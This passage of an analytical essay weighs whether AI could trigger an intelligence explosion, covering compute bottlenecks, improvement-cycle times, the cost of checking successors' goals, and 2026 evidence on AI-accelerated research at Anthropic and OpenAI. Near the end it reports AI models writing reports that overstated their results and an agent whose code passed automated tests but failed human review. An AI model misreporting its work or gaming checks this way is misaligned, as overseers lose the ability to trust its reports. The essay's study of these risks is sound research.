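$$2^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

This is a factor of about 5 when σ is 0.7 and about 30 when σ is 0.83, so a small difference in σ changes the result a lot.

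Davidson replied in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025) that figures from manufacturing are weak evidence about AI research. The studies behind those figures typically cover roughly twofold changes in the number of workers per machine, whereas an explosion would multiply the number of AI researchers many thousands of times. The studies also cover only changes in the number of workers, but AI researchers would become smarter and faster too. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times faster if everyone at their company were as good as its best employee.

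One commenter made the same point by imagining a world where a single slow researcher does all the work on AI, with as many chips as the real companies have. Someone in that world could use the formula to conclude that billions of superintelligent researchers would progress only a few times faster than that one researcher. Real companies already progress much faster than that. The formula describes changes from a particular starting point, so before applying it we have to know whether a shortage of researchers or of chips is holding back progress today.

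Better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more of them. A sceptic will answer that the experiments that matter are those close to the size of the largest models, which grow as fast as the algorithms improve. Davidson points out that the number of such experiments the world could run fell over the previous ten years, and progress didn't slow down. But total computing power was growing quickly during those years, so this doesn't show what would happen if it stopped growing. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, also found that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale take the most computing power to find and validate.

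Davidson thinks σ is probably between 0.83 and 1. In that range, the shortage of chips would hardly matter until AI had increased research labour about 100,000-fold. The dispute is therefore partly about how far an explosion would go. Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could produce the equivalent of a 100,000-fold increase in training computation in less than a year. Ho and Whitfill think that more analysis of past data won't help much, and suggest randomly assigning computing budgets to groups of researchers and comparing how much they discover.

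### The time an improvement cycle takes

When *r* = 2, the twentieth doubling takes about 12 hours, and software quality goes to infinity after 41 months, where the curve has a vertical asymptote. Nobody expects this to happen literally, partly because the model lets each improvement speed up research immediately. In practice, an AI has to finish an improvement before its successor can use it, and the longest training runs currently take three months or more.

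Ord defines the generation time as the time one round of improvement takes, and proves that growth can reach a vertical asymptote only if the generation time falls towards zero quickly enough. If each round adds a finite amount, software quality can become infinite by a certain date only if infinitely many rounds fit in before that date. They do fit if each round takes half as long as the one before, as in Solomonoff's calculation. But if round n takes 12/n months (12, 6, 4, 3 and so on), the total time grows without limit, so there is no asymptote even if each round makes the software a million times better.

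The size of the gains in each round hardly matters for this result. The gains can even shrink, as long as their total grows without limit. Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Small changes, such as rewriting the program that gives a model its tools, may take seconds, but they would soon run out unless the model itself improved. Designing a new way to manufacture chips can take decades.

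Growth can still be extremely fast without an asymptote. If each round takes three months and successive rounds multiply software quality by 2, 4, 16 and 256, the software is 32,768 times better after a year. An intelligence explosion requires AI to get far beyond human ability, which doesn't take infinite growth, so Ord's result changes the likely shape of an explosion more than its probability. Ord considers it quite plausible that growth would speed up while AI shortened the rounds, continue at a steady exponential rate once they could get no shorter, and level off as the possible improvements ran out. Even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year.

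The result also makes it harder to recognise an explosion from early data. If an AI's capabilities grew by 10%, 20% and 30% in three successive months, the standard model would suggest an approaching asymptote. But growth could continue in the same pattern forever without reaching one. Ord suggests that governments could require leading laboratories to report their generation times.

### What the premises imply for β

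The estimates of *r* mostly concern premise 2, because they measure how quickly developers have learned to do the same work with less computation. Unlike AIXItl, which gains almost nothing from faster computation, neural networks have improved quickly, and the estimates suggest a β roughly as large as λ. But these estimates come from years when developers were improving fairly similar systems. β might be higher for unfamiliar designs, if neural networks are as unreliable with them as Li and Teng's worst case allows. β must also rise eventually, because any task takes some minimum amount of computation.

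Premise 3 might not affect β. If the only thing missing is one good definition of embedded agents, the search for it could delay an explosion by years without making the later steps any harder. But the problem might return with every improvement, because a more complex agent has more of itself to understand. β would then be higher, perhaps by a lot. None of the estimates of *r* distinguishes these possibilities, and nobody seems to have measured how the difficulty changes as agents improve. It isn't clear what they would measure, since there is no scale on which one agent understands its place in the world twice as well as another.

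For premise 4, the answer depends on whether developers check that each successor keeps its goals. If they do, the check adds time to every round. Suppose that *r* is 2, as in the fastest case above, and that the first check takes two months and each later one takes 1.5 times as long as the one before.

| Doubling | Research (months) | Checking (months) | Total (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 2 | 14 |
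| Second | 8.5 | 3 | 11.5 |
| Third | 6 | 4.5 | 10.5 |
| Fourth | 4.2 | 6.8 | 11 |
| Fifth | 3 | 10.1 | 13.1 |

Progress accelerates until the third doubling and then slows down, although the research keeps getting faster. If every check took two months instead, each doubling would be shorter than the last but never take less than two months, so progress would have no vertical asymptote.

The effort needed to check a system's skills seems to rise slowly. In the statistical tests that Wu and colleagues designed, the hundredth test needs only about twice as many comparisons as the first to detect an improvement of the same size. Nobody has measured how the effort needed to check a system's goals rises with capability, and nobody can until there is a reliable test of goals.

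## What automated AI research shows so far

Most estimates of *r* use data from years when people did nearly all AI research. In 2026, AI systems did a growing share of this research at the leading companies, and outsiders began to measure the effect. If these systems speed up research, recursive self-improvement can begin while the problems in premises 3 and 4 remain unsolved, though it might stall long before an explosion.

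### An outside assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its Claude models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half METR employees spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen of its staff, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

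The main public measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR included models that Anthropic never released and dated them by when most employees could use them. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The real uncertainty is larger than the interval, which, as *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out, covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. The team wasn't unanimous about the conclusion, and said that 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have been surprising.

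METR also relied on evidence that the public can't see. Anthropic had the right to redact the assessment, and it removed most of what METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said this information could help other developers go faster. Readers can therefore debate the benchmark scores but have to trust METR about the rest of the evidence.

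The exact figure matters to Anthropic because its safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress, if AI is plausibly the cause. An estimate that could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 doesn't show which side of that threshold the company was on. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less sure in the private version of the same document, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the document's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

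### How much of the speed-up AI caused

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but thought that other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Most of its reasons for crediting AI are redacted. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more of them. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

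In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, with good reason. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* describes an earlier trial in which software developers took 19% longer with access to AI tools but believed the tools had made them faster. The early 2025 tools in that trial were much weaker, but people may be no better now at judging their own speed.

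Still, a large effect on individual researchers is compatible with a doubling overall. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hadn't seen the redacted evidence. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A model's capabilities depend on its software and on the computing power used to train it. If each supplied half of the earlier growth, and computing power keeps growing as before, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total.
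2. Finding better software takes researchers and chips for experiments. If both matter equally, progress is proportional to the square root of the researchers' work. Tripling it with the same chips takes nine times as much work.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the company needs more and more work just to keep up the new pace.

Cotra allows for a range in the first step and estimates a speed-up of about ten for the average researcher, but this is very uncertain. It is close to the 12 from the polls, though two rough estimates can easily agree by chance.

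The second step assumes that the chips available for experiments didn't grow faster than before. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, questions this. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power for training, but the chips that researchers use to test ideas are a different input. A company whose researchers suddenly get more done has a strong incentive to give them more chips. Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

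$$(\text{labour})^{0.55}\times(\text{experiment compute})^{0.45}$$

Suppose AI makes a company's researchers four times as productive. With the same chips, progress becomes 2.1 times as fast. If the company also gives them four times as many chips, progress becomes four times as fast. Relative speed has then risen by 3, from 1 to 4, and AI alone accounts for only 1.1 of that increase. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration was below 50%.

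AI may also deserve some credit for the extra chips in 2026, if the company bought or reassigned them because AI had made them more useful. But this is less helpful for predicting an explosion driven by software alone, in which the number of chips is fixed. A company can move chips from other uses to research only until it has no more to move.

### One speed-up or many

A doubling of the pace leads to an intelligence explosion only if better models keep speeding up research. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user's collection of notes, puts the recent trend in METR's graph at about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 before the pace doubled. At least three patterns fit one year of this data.

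| Pattern | Before | First year | Second year | Third year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single jump | 15 | 29 | 15 | 15 |
| A single change of pace | 15 | 29 | 29 | 29 |
| Each gain produces a larger one | 15 | 29 | 55 | 105 |

In the last row, the pace rises by a factor of 1.9 every year. Only this row looks like the beginning of an explosion.

The unreleased models' scores are evidence against a single jump, because newer models kept improving at the higher rate. But dprkay found that the data also fit a jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a larger family of models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier pace.

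The second row has a good explanation that doesn't involve AIs doing research, which the blogger nostalgebraist gives in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of notes on LessWrong. In 2024, OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast when the company introduced reasoning models, which learn by reinforcement to work through a problem in many steps. No one credited coding agents with this, since they weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's scores didn't speed up in 2024, but they did by about the same amount in late 2025, so perhaps Anthropic benefited from the same technique a year later. If AI research assistants had caused a second acceleration, we might expect some company's scores to have sped up twice, but the public scores show only one acceleration for each company.

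This fits the lower figure of 1.4 that METR got with models from all developers. It doesn't explain why METR still gave AI most of the credit after seeing the internal data, and the redactions make it hard for outsiders to resolve this.

Figures for the whole industry can also mislead because total revenue can grow faster even if no company's growth rate changes. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the revenue of AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at a rate of 8-fold a year in 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- or fourfold each year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share of it increased.

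Cotra's third step makes the rows harder to tell apart. If AI caused the change of pace, sustaining the new pace already requires AI to contribute more each year, because ideas keep getting harder to find. A steady 29 points a year could therefore come from a feedback loop just strong enough to offset the rising difficulty. The loop would produce an explosion only if it got stronger.

### The work that Claude leads

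The share of research that AI does by itself is a more direct measure of whether AI is taking over the work of improving AI. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised the work, and Anthropic's own models produced the ratings used in the estimate.

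Even if the figure is right and Claude finished its 26% instantly, the work as a whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74), assuming the other 74% took as long as before. Under Amdahl's law, the parts of a process we don't speed up limit the gain from the parts we do. By June, Claude was already producing so much code at Anthropic that human review had become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Claude also helps with work that it doesn't lead, so its total effect could exceed 1.35.

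The rise from 1% to 26% was rapid, but the last 26% may take much longer than the first, because companies presumably start by handing over the tasks that are easiest to specify and check. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes a projection by Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and AI does nearly all of it by the end of that year. Bot Mutiny's account supports some caution about this timeline, since METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although staff reported "signs of life".

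The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes three futures that Anthropic considers possible: progress stalls, progress continues with people choosing the direction, or AI systems take over the whole process of building their successors. Anthropic places itself in the second. People there still decide what each model is for and whether to keep it, which is how the company gets around premise 4. In the third future, people would no longer make those decisions, and the unsolved stability problem would return.

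### OpenAI's record of prediction

The clearest evidence on premise 2 comes from OpenAI. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes modern AI as mostly a way to harness the intelligence that comes from training a compressor, or equivalently a predictor, on a very large body of data, and Hutter would agree. Pachocki published the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Log-perplexity is a model's average penalty for predicting text, so lower is better. The figures include about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics (overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*, 2026).

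In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the record, which covers 13 models. They found that the penalty fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. Getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about two years and nine months at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

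As with Anthropic, the cause might be a single event. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user argues that most of the drop matches what was already public. OpenAI had failed to scale up this kind of training for two years. Around March 2026 it released a model nicknamed Spud, which its president described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company could then quickly use the chips it had accumulated. Two years of progress at the old rate would come to only 0.044, whereas nine months at the new rate come to 0.117. But the old rate was low partly because the scaling had failed, so the backlog could have been larger than the first figure suggests. gw thinks this should be the default explanation unless another proves better.

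There is some evidence that AI also contributed. According to Huxiu's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026), OpenAI reported that its coding agent had helped with insights into this kind of training. The share of two-to-four-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents finished unaided doubled from 23% to 46% between March and October. We can't tell from this how much of the sevenfold change was due to AI.

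It is also unclear to what extent better prediction improves research. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, two OpenAI models with about the same penalty but capability scores of 127 and 149. Reinforcement learning produced much of the difference, and the penalty measures a model before that stage. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, makes the same point about the measure in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports the opposite mismatch, in which two indices of capability show no break to match the one in OpenAI's record. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning.

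Even so, the record suggests that the problem in premise 2 is being solved in practice. Finite machines are getting better at the task that Solomonoff's method defines, and for most of 2026 they improved faster than before.

### Research without an answer key

METR's estimate is for well-specified tasks, and a computer can calculate a log-perplexity in minutes. Much research is neither so well specified nor so quick to score, because someone has to decide which question is worth asking, what would count as an answer, and whether a surprising result is a discovery or a mistake.

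Two studies from 2026 tested AI on work closer to this kind. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. The models could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both wrote reports that overstated their results. Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the task. They already knew of the human method, so their results don't show that they could have invented it.

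In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions that human researchers had answered in work not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but those researchers rejected both results.

Two questions and two models are a small sample, and developers have released better models since. But the failures are informative because they differ. Kirgis's agents could build whatever the research needed but did not produce findings that an expert would accept. Epoch's models missed a target that they could measure. A system can use a measurable score to check whether an idea worked, but it still needs an idea to test, and in AI research each check may require training a model.

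How developers train models probably explains part of the gap. Models can learn from attempts that a program grades automatically, but there is no similar way to grade a choice of research direction, which a few people judge months later and may disagree about. A model trained on an imperfect substitute for their judgment may learn only to satisfy the substitute. METR's 2025 progress report describes an early sign of this, an agent whose code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed human review.

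These results don't contradict METR's assessment. If AI writes and runs the experiments while people choose them, research can go twice as fast without any model producing good research ideas. In the engineering part of research, automation would then have avoided the difficulties the argument describes, but it would not yet have done so in the inventive part. Li and Teng's bound on errors in unfamiliar environments is one reason to expect the inventive part to take longer to automate.

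Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and on open-ended tasks. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously, but they don't assume it will end in superintelligence. They think the speed at which people and organisations change will determine how quickly AI has effects. Anthropic's code review bottleneck is a small example. However, Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year (*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

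The chasm matters most for premise 4, since nobody has a reliable test of a model's goals. If AI mainly speeds up work that has a score, capabilities will get further ahead of our ability to check models' goals, whether or not an intelligence explosion follows. Kaplan concludes from the uncertainty about alignment that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight".

### What forecasters expect

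Some well-informed people had expected a much smaller speed-up than METR reported. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who models AI's effect on AI progress, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Cotra called the assessment the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years, and argued that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Pachocki thinks fundamental advances in training could conceivably arrive in an "avalanche" as soon as 2027, as advances in mathematics have.

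In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Patel would earlier have said superintelligence was most of a decade away or more. The speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change, but it is a weaker reason than it looks, because proofs are among the easiest intellectual work to check. The forecast holds only if the methods that worked in mathematics also work for research that can't be checked this way, or if the checkable part of AI research is enough.

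Ege Erdil, who led the work that put *r* at 0.83 for chess programs, expects a longer wait. In a debate that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. That is still a high chance for a sceptic to give to something happening within about two years. Patel and Erdil also aren't predicting quite the same thing. AI could equal the best researchers and then improve only steadily, if each discovery made the next one hard enough.
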